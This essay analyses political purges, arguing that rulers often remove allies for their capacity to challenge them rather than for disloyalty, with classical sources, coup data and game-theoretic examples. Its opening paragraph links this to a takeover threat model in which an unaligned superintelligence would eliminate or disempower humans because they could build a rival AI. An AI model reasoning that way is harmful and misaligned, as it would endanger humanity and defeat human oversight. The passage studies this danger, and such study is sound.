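# Purging people for their capacity to challenge, and the same reasoning in an unaligned AI

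## Capacity and disloyalty: two different reasons to remove someone

In a purge, a leader removes a member of the ruling group by dismissing, exiling, imprisoning or killing them. Dictators often give a crime or conspiracy as the reason, but many of the people they remove are able, popular or well-placed allies, and nobody has produced evidence that they were plotting. One explanation is that the ruler cares less about what these people want than about what they could do. Some writers on AI safety expect the same reasoning from a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task) if it is unaligned, meaning that its goals are not the ones its makers or humanity would want it to have. They argue that it would judge humans by whether they could build a rival AI, whatever they intended. Nate Soares, in *But why would the AI kill us?*, points out that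 a humanity able to build one superintelligence could build another.

The idea appears in Herodotus's *Histories*, written in the fifth century BC. Periander, who had inherited the rule of Corinth from his father Cypselus, sent a messenger to ask Thrasybulus, the tyrant of Miletus, how he could govern most safely. Thrasybulus walked the messenger through a field of grain and kept asking him why he had come, while cutting off the tallest ears and throwing them away until he had ruined the best of the crop. He gave no other answer. The messenger complained to Periander that he had been sent to a madman who destroyed his own property. Periander took the advice to be that he should kill the townsmen "outstanding in influence or ability" (A. D. Godley's translation, 1920), and he went on to finish whatever killing and banishing his father had left undone.

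Thrasybulus chose which ears of grain to cut by height alone. Grain cannot be guilty of anything, and he gave his advice without asking whether anyone in Corinth was plotting, had a grievance, or had served Periander's family well. The messenger saw the drawback before Periander did. The tallest ears are the best of the harvest, and a ruler who follows the advice loses his ablest people.

The story is weak as history, because Herodotus puts it in the mouth of Socles, a Corinthian trying to talk the Spartans out of restoring a tyrant, and people told much the same tale about Tarquin of Rome. Sententiae Antiquae's *Zonaras 7.10 Part III* translates a passage in which the Byzantine chronicler Zonaras notices the resemblance. The story does show that Greeks of the time knew the reasoning and thought it typical of tyrants. Socles' speech also contains a purer case. The oligarchs who ruled Corinth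 learned from an oracle that the newborn Cypselus would bring them down, and they sent ten of their number to kill him. The baby smiled at the first man, and none of the ten could go through with it. His mother hid him in a chest, and he grew up to take the city. Nobody could have accused an infant of disloyalty. But the oligarchs had a prophecy of what the child would do, while Periander could see only what his leading citizens were able to do.

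### Purges, elites and coups

Scholars disagree on what counts as a purge. Matthews, in *Political purges and their importance for dictators*, notes that some authors require the victim to be jailed or killed, while others include dismissals and demotions. The wider sense is more useful here because a general who loses his command can no longer turn it against the ruler, whether or not he also goes to prison. A demotion counts if it puts the person outside the ruling group. Moving a minister from one seat in the inner circle to another is a reshuffle. Baturo and Olar warn that researchers sometimes group reshuffles with purges.

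In this literature, "an elite" is one member of the small group that shares power with a ruler and could help remove the ruler. Authors differ on how wide that group is. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, looks at people in key positions with legitimate access to armed force, including officers and the civilians at the top of the security services. Goldring and Matthews (2021), in *To Purge or Not to Purge?*, include other civilians too, reasoning that they also affect whether coups happen. They caution that the formal cabinet may not include the people who hold power. The Soviet cabinet held many technocrats who administered the state, while real power might lie in a party committee or, in other regimes, a military board.

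A coup is an attempt by insiders to remove a ruler by unconstitutional means, typically by force or the threat of it. Powell and Thyne (2011) count attempts by any elite within the state apparatus, whereas some earlier authors counted only those by the armed forces. They also require that the target be the chief executive, so they exclude the 1959 case in which military pressure forced out the cabinet of the Argentine president Frondizi but Frondizi stayed in office. In the list of coups they maintain, an attempt counts as successful if the plotters or their agents hold power for at least seven days.

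### Capacity, disloyalty and evidence

Capacity to challenge is the chance that a person's attempt to replace the ruler would succeed if it were made. Disloyalty is a present willingness to help remove the ruler. The two enter the ruler's risk from any one ally as separate factors:

chance that the ally removes the ruler = chance that the ally tries × chance of success if the ally tries

The risk an ally poses is the chance that he attempts a coup multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Disloyalty affects the first number, and capacity is the second. Sudduth's mathematical model of purges also includes the probability that a coup succeeds if the elites launch one. Suppose a general has a 2 percent chance of attempting a coup and would succeed half the time. The risk from him is 1 percent. A minor official who is certain to try, but would succeed one time in a thousand, poses a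 risk of 0.1 percent. The general is ten times as dangerous as the official, even though he is far more loyal.

The case for purging by capacity assumes that the ruler cannot rule out an attempt by the general. If he could, the product would be zero, and so would the risk, however many regiments the general commanded. He may be unable to rule one out because he cannot know what the general is thinking today, or because a general who is loyal today may change. Disloyalty, as defined, concerns only the present, so a loyal ally might still make an attempt later.

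An observation is evidence of disloyalty if it is more likely when the person is disloyal than when he is loyal. An intercepted letter to fellow plotters qualifies, since loyal people rarely write such letters. A confession under torture is weak evidence at best, because loyal people confess under torture too. How much the evidence should change the ruler's estimate depends on the ratio of the two likelihoods. Suppose one general in twenty is disloyal, so the odds that any given general is disloyal are 1 to 19. A report that is ten times as likely to reach the ruler about a disloyal general as about a loyal one shifts the odds to 10 to 19, or about a one in three chance. If the ruler instead learns that the general is adored by his troops, and loyal and disloyal generals are equally often adored, he has learned a good deal about the general's capacity, but the odds of disloyalty stay at 1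 to 19.

In practice, capacity and disloyalty are harder to separate. If talented people are more tempted to challenge a ruler because they are more likely to win, then talent is weak evidence of disloyalty, and a ruler who purges the able may believe that he is purging the disloyal. Sudduth's definition of the elimination of elites also combines the two. It refers to the removal from key positions of people who show "high levels of ability and ambition", and while ability belongs to capacity, ambition is closer to willingness. *Purging Militaries*, Sudduth's later article on a dataset of military purges, separates the two more clearly. It has one code for purges meant to reduce the influence of rivals who are popular among other elites and whom the ruler therefore suspects, and another for purges that punish officers who had planned to overthrow the leader, though a single purge can receive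 both codes.

### The four combinations

If capacity and disloyalty are each rated high or low, there are four kinds of ally. The table compares a ruler who removes people only for disloyalty with one who removes them only for capacity.

| Kind of ally | Ruler who purges for disloyalty | Ruler who purges for capacity | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and disloyal | Removes | Removes | Leonid Brezhnev shortly before he replaced Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 |
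| Capable and loyal | Keeps | Removes | A founding comrade who commands troops and has never wavered |
| Harmless and disloyal | Removes | Keeps | A planning minister with no troops and no following who would welcome a coup |
| Harmless and loyal | Keeps | Keeps | A planning minister, equally weak, who is content to serve |

Khrushchev had both reasons to remove Brezhnev, and lost office because he did not remove him. Neither ruler in the table would remove the contented planning minister. They disagree only about the loyal comrade with troops and the disgruntled minister without any.

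A purge of a powerful plotter fits both explanations, so even a long list of such purges is little evidence of which reason moves dictators. Better evidence comes from how dictators treat powerful people who were loyal and weak people who were not. Goldring and Matthews recognize this when they discuss the people who entered the ruling group with the dictator at the start of the regime. They write that these people are the most threatening because they are the most powerful, even though shared experience might be expected to make them loyal.

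It is hard to be certain that a purged ally was both capable and loyal, because nobody can observe loyalty directly and a ruler who has removed someone has a strong motive to call him a traitor. Muhammad bin Nayef, the former crown prince of Saudi Arabia, shows the difficulty. Goldring and Matthews, in *The Logic of Autocratic Purges*, describe him as the biggest threat to Mohammad bin Salman's succession to the throne. His place in the royal family would have made him a threat even if he had never plotted. King Salman dismissed him from all his posts in 2017, and the charge of treason came only after his arrest in March 2020. That order of events is consistent with a purge for capacity, with the accusation added later, but it does not prove that he was loyal.

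The two reasons do not cover every purge. *Purging Militaries* also has categories for incompetence, crime, disagreement over policy and pressure from foreign countries. Edward Goldring's 2026 book *Purges*, the subject of an interview by Miranda Melcher, adds scapegoats, whom a dictator purges to calm an angry public and who may be neither capable nor disloyal.

### What rulers do, what works and what is right

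People easily confuse three different claims: that rulers purge people for their capacity to challenge them, that doing so helps rulers stay in power, and that it is justified. This is partly because the story of the grain field can illustrate all three.

Rulers might habitually purge able people and be worse off for it. Goldring finds that purges help dictators consolidate power early in their tenure but weaken those who have ruled for a long time. Trying to remove someone can also provoke the coup it was meant to prevent. Sudduth recounts that when Pakistan's Prime Minister Sharif dismissed the powerful army chief Pervez Musharraf in 1999, Musharraf's supporters arrested Sharif and took over the key state buildings within 17 hours. Conversely, the advice could be sound but rulers could fail to follow it, because they need their able allies too much or, like the ten oligarchs with the baby,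 cannot bring themselves to do it.

Socles plainly believed that tyrants behave as Thrasybulus advised, and he gave this to the Spartans as a reason to have no tyrants. Someone can accept that purging innocent people would keep a ruler safe and still think it a crime. The discussion below covers how rulers behave and whether that behavior keeps them in power. Whether it is morally justified is a separate question that needs different arguments.

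### Why dictators fear insiders

All this assumes, with good reason, that the danger to a dictator comes from the people around him. Svolik observes in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* that dictators rarely control enough resources to govern alone, so they share power with generals, party figures and traditional notables. No independent authority can enforce their bargain, and if it breaks down, violence ultimately settles the dispute. These allies already control the troops and offices that a takeover requires. They also need few helpers. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz note in *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies* that a handful of people can carry out a coup, whereas a revolt requires tens of thousands.

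*Purging Militaries* gives the usual statistic for this point, that about three quarters of dictators who lose power lose it through a coup, and cites a 2009 article by Svolik. The fuller count in Svolik's book gives a lower share and covers only leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means. He lists 316 such authoritarian leaders who held office between 1946 and 2008, and could establish how 303 of them lost power. Insiders removed 205 (68 percent), popular uprisings removed 32, public pressure to democratize led 30 to step down, assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. The count leaves out dictators who died naturally in office, lost an election, were voted out by a ruling body or handed over to an heir. "Coup" here means any forced removal by regime insiders, with or without soldiers.

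Roughly two thirds of the dictators in Svolik's data, who served between 1946 and 2008, lost power by nonconstitutional means, so insiders removed somewhat under half of all the dictators. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz, who extended the data to 2012, found that military coups accounted for almost half of all autocrats' exits in the 1960s and 1970s but less than a tenth in the last decade they covered. They attribute the fall partly to the decline of military regimes, in which coups are the normal way to change leaders, and partly to Western governments' practice of suspending aid after a coup. Coups remain a danger. In late August 2026, young soldiers mutinied against Niger's ruling junta (ABC News, *Inside the 24-hour mutiny that threatened Niger's ruling junta*, 2026), and Powell and Thyne have tentatively added the mutiny to their list of coup attempts.

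A low number of coups can understate the threat dictators face from insiders, because some dictators have already dealt with it. Svolik observes that rulers who have stripped their allies of the power to threaten them tend to leave office for unrelated reasons. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising ended Muammar Qaddafi's rule, and Stalin died of a stroke. All three had purged the people who might have carried out a coup, and none of their exits appears in the data as one.

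## What makes an ally dangerous: ability, popularity and position

A ruler who judges his allies by their capacity to challenge him has to guess how likely a coup by each of them would be to succeed. He can consider a person's ability to plan and carry out a takeover, their popularity, or how many people would follow them, and their position, which gives them troops, subordinates and contacts. Each of these raises the chance of success, and some people have one without the others.

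### Ability

In Xenophon's imagined dialogue *Hiero*, Hiero, the tyrant of Syracuse, explains to the poet Simonides why a tyrant's life is wretched. He says tyrants can recognize a brave, wise or upright man as easily as anyone else can, but they fear such men instead of admiring them. The brave might fight for freedom, the wise might plot against them, and the people might want the upright as their leaders.

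Wisdom adds to a person's capacity because it helps them devise a better plot. Courage also affects willingness, because it makes a person more likely to attempt one. An upright man may not want power, but Hiero fears him because other people might want him to rule.

Hiero chooses the men he employs for their motives, though he gets rid of others for their abilities. He trusts unjust men because they too would suffer if the city freed itself, vicious men because they enjoy the licence he gives them, and servile men because they have no desire for freedom. He complains that he can see the good in some men and yet has to employ others.

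Rulers fear an able ally more once he has used his ability to win something. In the chapter of his early sixteenth-century *Discourses* titled *Whether a people or a prince is the more ungrateful*, Machiavelli argues that a general who conquers territory for his prince gains credit with the enemy, the prince's subjects and his own soldiers, whom he has enriched. The victory immediately makes the prince suspicious, and an arrogant word or act by the general then makes him more so. The prince looks for a way to kill the general or take away his credit, perhaps by claiming that he won by luck, that the enemy were cowards, or that other commanders deserve the praise. These claims don't reduce the general's skill, so they help the prince only if the general's reputation is part of the danger.

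Good judgment can also make a deputy dangerous, even if he does not want to rule. Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled this in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A more competent deputy is better at telling when the ruler is likely to fall, so he is more tempted to change sides at that point.

Suppose, for illustration, that half of all plots succeed. A deputy gains 10 if he joins a plot that succeeds, loses 15 if he joins one that fails, and gets nothing if he stays out. If he cannot tell strong plots from weak ones, he expects to lose 2.5 by joining, so he always stays loyal. Now take a deputy whose judgment is right four times out of five. When he thinks a plot is strong, it succeeds 80 percent of the time, so he expects to gain 5 by joining. He joins those plots and turns down the rest, which makes him a danger to the ruler even if he is as fond of the ruler as the first deputy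 is.

In this example, a more competent deputy is more likely to turn on the ruler, and the plots he joins are more likely to succeed. The argument is theoretical. In The Moscow Times' *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (2013), one of its two authors calls it a "toy model", good for a rough idea of how things work but often impractical for precise estimates. In this model, the deputy only helps with someone else's plot. Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model that builds on it by letting the deputy try to take the ruler's place himself, through a palace or military coup.

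### Popularity

However able the plotter, other people have to take a risk for him. In the model of coups in *Empirical Global Games of Regime Change* (2026), someone who joins a coup that fails gets none of the benefits and pays a cost. If a person would gain *b* from success and lose *k* from failure, joining is worthwhile only when

chance of success > *k* / (*b* + *k*)

Someone who stands to lose three times as much as he could gain needs to be more than 75 percent sure of success before joining. But the chance of success depends on how many others join, and they are all trying to judge whether he will.

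Suppose that ten officers all want the ruler gone, and that a coup will succeed if at least six of them join. An officer who joins gains 1 if the coup succeeds and loses 3 if it fails, so he wants to be more than 75 percent sure that at least five of the other nine will join. If he thinks each of them is as likely to join as not, independently of the rest, the chance of that is only 50 percent, so all ten officers stay at home. If a general they all respect is ready to lead, and this raises each officer's estimate for each of the others from 50 to 70 percent, the chance that at least five of the nine will join rises to 90 percent. All ten then go ahead, even though none of them dislikes the ruler any more than before.

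*Coordination, Learning, and Coups*, an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, also assumes that officers want to join a coup only if others do. Once a regime has survived an attempt, everyone knows that it is fairly strong. Officers may then never rebel, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects that nobody else will. Such a ruler can tolerate a great deal of resentment, but he has more reason to worry about someone who could change what the officers expect of each other.

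Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, makes a similar point about riots. The members of a mob have to know when to act together, and an open leader solves that problem for them. The authorities therefore try to identify and remove leaders. This can work even though it leaves every grievance in place. Schelling adds that it can also fail, because an "incident" can serve as the signal instead if it makes everyone confident that he will not be acting alone.

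A popular person can fill this role without seeking it. If plotters disagree about who should rule, but each believes the others would accept a certain retired marshal, the marshal becomes their candidate even if nobody has asked him. Hiero worries about upright men for this reason. The previous section's formula, the chance that an ally tries multiplied by the chance that he succeeds, therefore understates the danger from a popular ally, because other people may try in his name. He could refuse them, but the ruler cannot count on that.

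A popular leader cannot be sure that people will follow him. *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games* (2022) models a visible leader, such as the vanguard of a revolution, who acts before a group of followers decides what to do. The leader takes a risk that the followers do not, because he may commit himself and then find that they fail to act together. Whether they do what he hopes depends partly on how good everyone's information is.

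The danger an ally poses also depends on who admires him. The political scientist Naunihal Singh examined coup attempts worldwide from 1950 to 2000 and studied seven attempts in Ghana in detail, using hundreds of hours of interviews. According to *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*, Good Authority's review of his book *Seizing Power*, he argues that plotters succeed by convincing people in the military that almost everyone else in the military already supports them, for example by seizing the main radio station. He rejects the idea that the stronger or more popular side wins. Another review, in Australian Outlook, reports that he found a high correlation between the plotters' rank and their success. If Singh is right, a general whom officers expect each other to follow is far more dangerous than a poet whom the whole country loves.

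### Position

Rank matters partly because a senior commander can send units to seize the radio station in a coup. He can also influence what other officers hear, and in Singh's account successful plotters bluff senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined them. Few civilian posts offer similar means of taking power. Goldring and Matthews contrast elites who control the armed forces or state security with those who run an economic planning board or a social ministry.

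Command of troops is only part of a person's position. Goldring and Matthews give three reasons why first-generation elites, those who entered the ruling group when the regime began, alongside its leader, are especially powerful:

- **They bargained for their offices.** A new leader cannot run the state alone, so the people he needs can demand strong posts and a good deal of independence. Later arrivals take what he allots them. He has usually screened them for loyalty, and he can choose among many candidates.
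- **Their subordinates depend on them.** A new regime removes or sidelines much of the old administration, and its first ministers and commanders fill the gaps with people they trust. Those people owe their jobs to their patron and may lose them if he falls, so they have reason to stand by him. A successor inherits staff whom somebody else chose, and some of them may undermine him to get ahead.
- **They know the other leaders.** Regimes that begin with a seizure of power begin with a conspiracy, and conspirators have to trust each other. Even those who end up on bad terms have learned what the others are capable of and what they want. People who rise later lack this knowledge, and the dictator often sets them to compete with one another.

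The last of these reduces the problem that faced the ten officers, who stayed at home because they could not predict what the others would do. People who have already overthrown one government together can guess much better who would join them in overthrowing another.

A ruler can take away an ally's office by decree, but not his subordinates' gratitude or his old comrades' trust. Goldring and Matthews argue that a founder who loses his post but stays free can still use his networks to plot revenge.

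Researchers can establish when someone joined the ruling group more easily than they can measure influence, but the date is only a stand-in for power. It treats a founder whose followers have drifted away the same as one who still runs the army, and it misses a latecomer who has built his own following. Still, as the theory predicts, dictators in the data purged founders more often than later arrivals.

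Machiavelli's advice to a victorious general includes a list of ways to gain position. In *How princes and commonwealths may avoid the vice of ingratitude*, he tells the general either to give up his command at once and put himself in the prince's hands, so that the prince has nothing to suspect, or to keep what he has won for himself. To keep it, the general should gain the goodwill of his soldiers and fellow citizens, make friends with neighbouring rulers, put his own men in the fortified towns, bribe the army's chief officers and get rid of those he cannot bribe. Machiavelli thinks that generals will do neither, because people are rarely wholly good or wholly bad, and that the prince will crush them while they hesitate. His earlier chapter on ingratitude describes how Ferdinand of Aragon stripped Gonsalvo of Cordova of his position after Gonsalvo had conquered Naples for him. Gonsalvo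 was as good a general as before, but Ferdinand took away his command of the army, then the fortresses, and finally brought him back to Spain, where he died in disgrace.

Machiavelli also explains why the Roman Republic seldom feared its generals. So many citizens had won victories that they checked one another. A person's capacity to challenge the state therefore depends partly on how many rivals are equally capable. Scipio was the exception. His youth, rapid victories and fame set him so far apart that even the magistrates were in awe of him. The elder Cato said that no city was free if its magistrates feared one of its citizens.

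### People who have only one of the three

Someone who is able, popular and well placed is an obvious threat. *The Athenian Constitution*, a history probably by a student of Aristotle, records that Pisistratus made himself tyrant of Athens when he was both a popular leader and a general. People who have only one of these advantages are harder to judge.

A brilliant technician with no troops or followers has almost no capacity to challenge a ruler on his own. Goldring and Matthews describe how, in South Vietnam after 1965, a committee of officers decided policy while a second committee, made up largely of technocrats and lower-ranked officers, administered the state. They left such technocrats out of their data on ruling groups. A technician becomes dangerous when he lends his skill to someone else, for instance by telling a plotter that the ruler is weak, as in Egorov and Sonin's model. Plutarch,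 in *Aristides* (1914 translation), reports that the Athenians banished Damon because they thought him extraordinarily wise. Damon had taught Pericles, who became the city's leading politician. That connection may have made Damon more alarming, though Plutarch gives only his wisdom as the reason.

Aristides, whom the Athenians called "the Just", was a beloved figure with no troops. According to Plutarch's *Life of Aristides*, Aristides's rival Themistocles spread a story that he had done away with the public courts by settling everyone's disputes in private, and so had made himself a monarch, "saving only the armed body-guard". Popularity mattered more in Athens, where citizens decided by voting, than it does in a modern dictatorship, where soldiers decide who rules and a man without them is usually no threat. Even in a dictatorship, though, a beloved figure can quickly become dangerous if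 someone with troops decides to act in his name.

A royal child can threaten a ruler through position alone. He has no skill, no troops and no achievements to admire, and his own attempt to seize power would certainly fail, so by the strict definition he has no capacity to challenge. But people who want to replace the ruler have to agree on a successor, and the old king's son will occur to all of them. Schelling observes that when people must coordinate without discussion, tradition gives them one "conspicuous candidate". He is writing about rules and customs, but the point applies just as well to heirs.

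Collatinus helped to free Rome from its kings, but the Romans then exiled him. In a passage of the *Discourses* that appears in First Things' *Machiavelli on Ingratitude*, Machiavelli writes that they did so only because he was called Tarquin, as the kings had been. The popularity that matters in a coup is the expectation that others will accept someone, whether or not they like him, and a family name can give a person that from birth.

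### Ostracism

The Athenians had a regular procedure, ostracism, for removing a citizen who stood too far above the rest. The citizens carried it out rather than a leader, so it was not strictly a purge, but it shows how someone can be removed for their capacity without any pretence that they committed a crime.

*For Themistocles of Phrearrhioi, on Account of Honour* (Barbato 2021) describes how ostracism worked in Athens. Each year the assembly voted on whether to hold one. If it agreed, the citizens met again later in the year, and each wrote a name on a piece of broken pottery, called an ostrakon. If they cast at least 6,000 votes, the man with the most had to leave Athens for ten years, but he kept his property. Plutarch says that ostracism was not a punishment for wrongdoing and illustrates this with a story about the vote against Aristides. An illiterate man who did not recognize Aristides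 asked him to write "Aristides" on his ostrakon. Aristides asked what harm Aristides had done him. The man said none, but he was tired of hearing him called "the Just" everywhere. Aristides wrote the name and handed the ostrakon back.

According to *The Athenian Constitution*, the Athenians passed the law of ostracism as a precaution against men in high office, with Pisistratus in mind. For three years they used it against friends of the former tyrants, whom they had some reason to think disloyal. In the fourth year they began to remove others who seemed too powerful, starting with Xanthippus, who had no connection with the tyrants. The Athenians had banished these men rather than killing them, so they were able to recall them all, including Aristides, when the Persian king Xerxes advanced on Greece.

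In *Politics*, Aristotle defends this reasoning. Democracies prize equality above all, he says, so they banish people who have too much influence through wealth, friends or anything else. He compares this to the myth in which the Argonauts left Heracles behind because he far surpassed the rest of the crew. He also thinks critics of tyranny are not entirely right to condemn the advice about cutting down the tallest ears of grain, since oligarchies and democracies need the same policy. Great powers apply it to whole peoples: Athens humbled Samos, Chios and Lesbos in breach of its treaties with them, and the Persian king repeatedly crushed the Medes and Babylonians. Similarly, a chorus-master turns away a singer who is louder or better than all the others. In each example, the target is out of proportion to the rest and need not be guilty of anything.

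Aristotle finds "a kind of political justice" in ostracism where someone's superiority is plain, but he would prefer a lawgiver to design the state so that it never needs such a remedy. He complains that in practice cities used ostracism for factional purposes and not for the good of their constitutions. He also makes an exception for a person of outstanding virtue, whom it would be wrong to expel and as absurd to rule over as Zeus. In his view, everyone should gladly obey such a person as king. Xenophon's Hiero fears the upright because the people might want them as leaders, which is close to what Aristotle recommends.

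It is less certain how often the Athenians banished people for their power alone. Barbato notes that no surviving fifth-century source explicitly links ostracism with the prevention of tyranny. Aristotle wrote in the following century. Plutarch, who lived much later, thought that the voters envied Aristides and called their envy fear of tyranny.

The sherds show mixed motives. One voter wrote that he was voting against Themistocles "on account of honour", and others complained about Megacles' horses. The law did not require evidence of disloyalty, but some voters plainly thought they had it. They accused a man named Leagros of treason or called Callias a Persian sympathizer, and one drew Callias in Persian clothes with a bow. Thucydides writes that the Athenians ostracized Hyperbolus, the last man they removed this way, for his wickedness and the shame he brought on the city, and not because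 they feared his power.

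## Why a record of loyalty gives little protection

The Athenians could send a man away for ten years without deciding whether he was loyal. A dictator who removes a general after twenty years of faithful service seems to be ignoring good evidence, since those years ought to count for something. The argument that they count for little has five premises:

1. A ruler who falls to a coup loses a great deal, possibly including his life.
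2. He cannot see what his allies want, and a disloyal ally has every reason to behave like a loyal one.
3. An ally who is loyal today may change.
4. Nobody can make an ally keep a promise never to challenge the ruler once he would gain by breaking it.
5. The ruler can judge an ally's capacity to challenge him more easily than the ally's intentions, and capacity changes more slowly.

If these premises all hold, the danger he sees in each ally depends mainly on the ally's capacity to challenge him, though willingness to do so still matters. Each premise is open to dispute.

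### A rule for removal

Besides the risk from an ally, the ruler has to consider how much he himself would lose in a successful coup and what it would cost to remove the ally. He should then

remove the ally if willingness × chance of success × loss > cost of removal

Willingness here means the ruler's estimate of how likely the ally is to challenge him. The drawbacks of removing the ally include losing his services and the danger that he or his friends will fight back.

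Suppose a ministry clerk hates the ruler, and the ruler is 90 percent sure of it, but an attempt by the clerk to seize power would succeed only one time in a thousand. A general has served well for years, and the ruler thinks there is only a 5 percent chance that he is disloyal, but his attempt would succeed 40 percent of the time. Assume for simplicity that disloyal people always try and loyal people never do. The clerk then poses a risk of 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the general a risk of 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.02, which is about 22 times as large.

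Suppose the ruler tests the general by having agents pose as plotters and invite him to join them. He passes if he reports them. Ninety percent of loyal generals report the plot, and the rest keep quiet to avoid trouble. Forty percent of disloyal generals also report it, because they suspect a trap. Among a thousand generals like this one, 50 are disloyal and 950 are loyal, so 20 disloyal generals and 855 loyal ones pass. A general who passes still has a 2.3 percent chance of being disloyal. The risk from him is 0.009, about ten times the risk from the clerk.

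Failing the test is stronger evidence of disloyalty than passing it is of loyalty. A loyal general is only 2.25 times as likely to pass as a disloyal one, while a disloyal general is six times as likely to fail as a loyal one. Even so, 95 of the 125 generals who fail are loyal, so a ruler who purged everyone who failed would remove about three loyal generals for each disloyal one.

To bring the general's risk down to the clerk's, the ruler would need evidence about 23 times as likely to come from a loyal general as from a disloyal one. Four tests like this one would be enough if the results were independent. They probably wouldn't be, because a disloyal general who recognized the first trap is likely to recognize the next three.

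Whether the general keeps his post depends on how much the ruler has at stake. As another simplification, the ruler in the table loses the same amount by removing any person.

| Loss from a coup, as a multiple of the cost of removal | Highest risk the ruler accepts | General, untested | General who has passed the test | Disloyal clerk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | Keeps | Keeps | Keeps |
| 100 | 1% | Removes | Keeps | Keeps |
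| 1,000 | 0.1% | Removes | Removes | Keeps |

The general's proof of loyalty saves him in the middle row but not in the bottom row, where the ruler would spare him only if he were more than 99.75 percent sure of the general's loyalty. The clerk survives in every row, although the ruler is nearly certain that the clerk is disloyal.

The rule only makes sense if the loss is finite. If a ruler regarded losing power as infinitely bad, any risk above zero would justify a purge, however much the purge harmed him, and he would have to remove the clerk, the general and the men he had sent to arrest them. The loss also varies between rulers, and one who expects to retire safely has less reason to purge a trusted general than one who expects to be executed. Khrushchev died in retirement seven years after Brezhnev replaced him. Musharraf's supporters arrested Sharif in 1999, but Sharif became prime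 minister of Pakistan again in 2013.

### Loyalty that anyone can imitate

The best-known argument for judging others by their capabilities concerns states. In *Can China Rise Peacefully?*, Mearsheimer sets out offensive realism, his theory that great powers compete for dominance because no higher authority protects them. He argues that a state can see and count another state's weapons but cannot see its intentions, which are in its leaders' heads. If there is even a small chance that a well-armed neighbour is hostile, a state has reason to fear it. Assurances do little to help because, as Mearsheimer (2010) observes in *The Gathering Storm*, they are easy to give and leaders have lied to foreign audiences.

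No court or police force has authority over both a dictator and his general. The general can swear loyalty every morning, but a plotter would do the same, so his oaths are little evidence that he is loyal.

An ally's conduct is better evidence of loyalty than his words, but its value depends on whether he could have got away with betrayal. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, notes that states with hostile aims often cooperate because others constrain them, and that those constraints loosen as they grow stronger. Their good behaviour while weak may therefore be poor evidence of what they will do later. Mearsheimer makes the same point about China, which in 2010 was in no position to pick a fight with the United States. An ally may likewise have served for twenty years without ever having had the chance to mount a successful coup. Brezhnev was Khrushchev's protégé before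 he replaced him.

A model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd shows why a disloyal ally might behave perfectly for a long time. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe a version with two players, each of whom may be benign or hostile. Neither knows which the other is. They play two rounds for different stakes, and in each round both choose whether to cooperate or defect. The payoffs, before multiplying by the stakes, are as follows:

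| Outcome | Benign player gets | Hostile player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects while the other cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| The player cooperates while the other defects | −1 | −1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |

A hostile player who defects in the first round gains one unit more than by cooperating, but he gives himself away and loses the chance to gain two units by exploiting a benign partner in the second. With these payoffs, he defects early only if the ratio of first-round to second-round stakes is at least twice the probability that his partner is benign. If that probability is 95 percent, the first round must be worth at least 1.9 times as much as the second. Otherwise he cooperates in the first round, as a benign player would, so his partner can't tell from that round whether he is hostile.

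The more two people trust each other, the more a traitor gains by waiting. A trusted general who wants the throne has no reason to steal the regimental payroll. His honesty with the payroll is good evidence that he isn't a thief, but little evidence of whether he wants the throne.

### Loyalty that does not last

Even a perfect test of loyalty would show only what the general wants today. Suppose he is certainly loyal now but has a 2 percent chance each year of turning disloyal for good. His chance of staying loyal for twenty years is 0.98 to the 20th power, or about 67 percent, which leaves about a 33 percent chance that he turns. If he would make one attempt to bring the ruler down after turning, with a 40 percent chance of success, the overall chance that he brings the ruler down within the twenty years is about 13 percent. That is more than six times the risk he posed in the first example,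 when the ruler was not sure of him.

Mearsheimer thinks future intentions are unknowable mainly because nobody knows who will be running a country in five or ten years. That reason is much weaker for a single ally, who will still be the same man. Mearsheimer's other reason, that circumstances change, still applies. A general may turn against the ruler because he loses a promotion to a rival, sees the ruler fall ill, or starts to worry about what will happen to his sons under the next ruler. He may also turn because he notices that the ruler suspects him.

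The 2 percent is invented, and the conclusion depends heavily on it. If gratitude and habit make people more loyal as they serve, the yearly chance may be far lower, and at 0.2 percent it adds up to only about 4 percent over twenty years. The ruler can also wait, keep watching the general, and remove him if he shows signs of turning. If the ruler would notice three quarters of such changes in time, the 33 percent falls to about 8 percent. The argument from changing intentions is therefore strongest when the ruler couldn't see a change, or when the general could act before the ruler could respond.

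### Promises that nobody can enforce

A promise from the general never to challenge the ruler would not be enough, for a reason Hobbes gave in *Leviathan* in 1651. Promises get their strength from people's fear of what will happen if they break them, he wrote, because "nothing is more easily broken than a man's word". Where no common power keeps everyone in awe, people have no such fear and cannot rely on each other. For Hobbes, the most reasonable way for a person to protect himself is then anticipation, which means mastering other people, by force or trickery, until he sees "no other power great enough to endanger him".

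Hobbes thinks that because some people enjoy conquest for its own sake, even those who would happily live within modest bounds must increase their power to survive for long. He also holds that nobody can give up the right to resist someone who comes to kill him. So a general cannot seriously promise to stay obedient no matter what the ruler does, and his promise is least reliable when he thinks the ruler is about to purge him.

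Hobbes says that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by secret plotting or by joining with others. This seems to count against purging by capacity, because it would make a clerk nearly as dangerous as a general. But a clerk can kill a ruler without being able to replace him. A ruler who cares only about his life should worry about his clerks as well as his generals. Still, among the dictators in Svolik's count, insiders removed about ten times as many as assassins killed.

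Hobbes's people distrust each other partly because some of them might be conquerors. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) shows that two sides can fail to keep the peace even if each knows exactly what the other wants. War harms both sides, so there should always be some deal that both would prefer to fighting. Sometimes they cannot reach it because of a commitment problem, in which a promise would benefit both sides but one side does not believe it because the other will later gain by breaking it.

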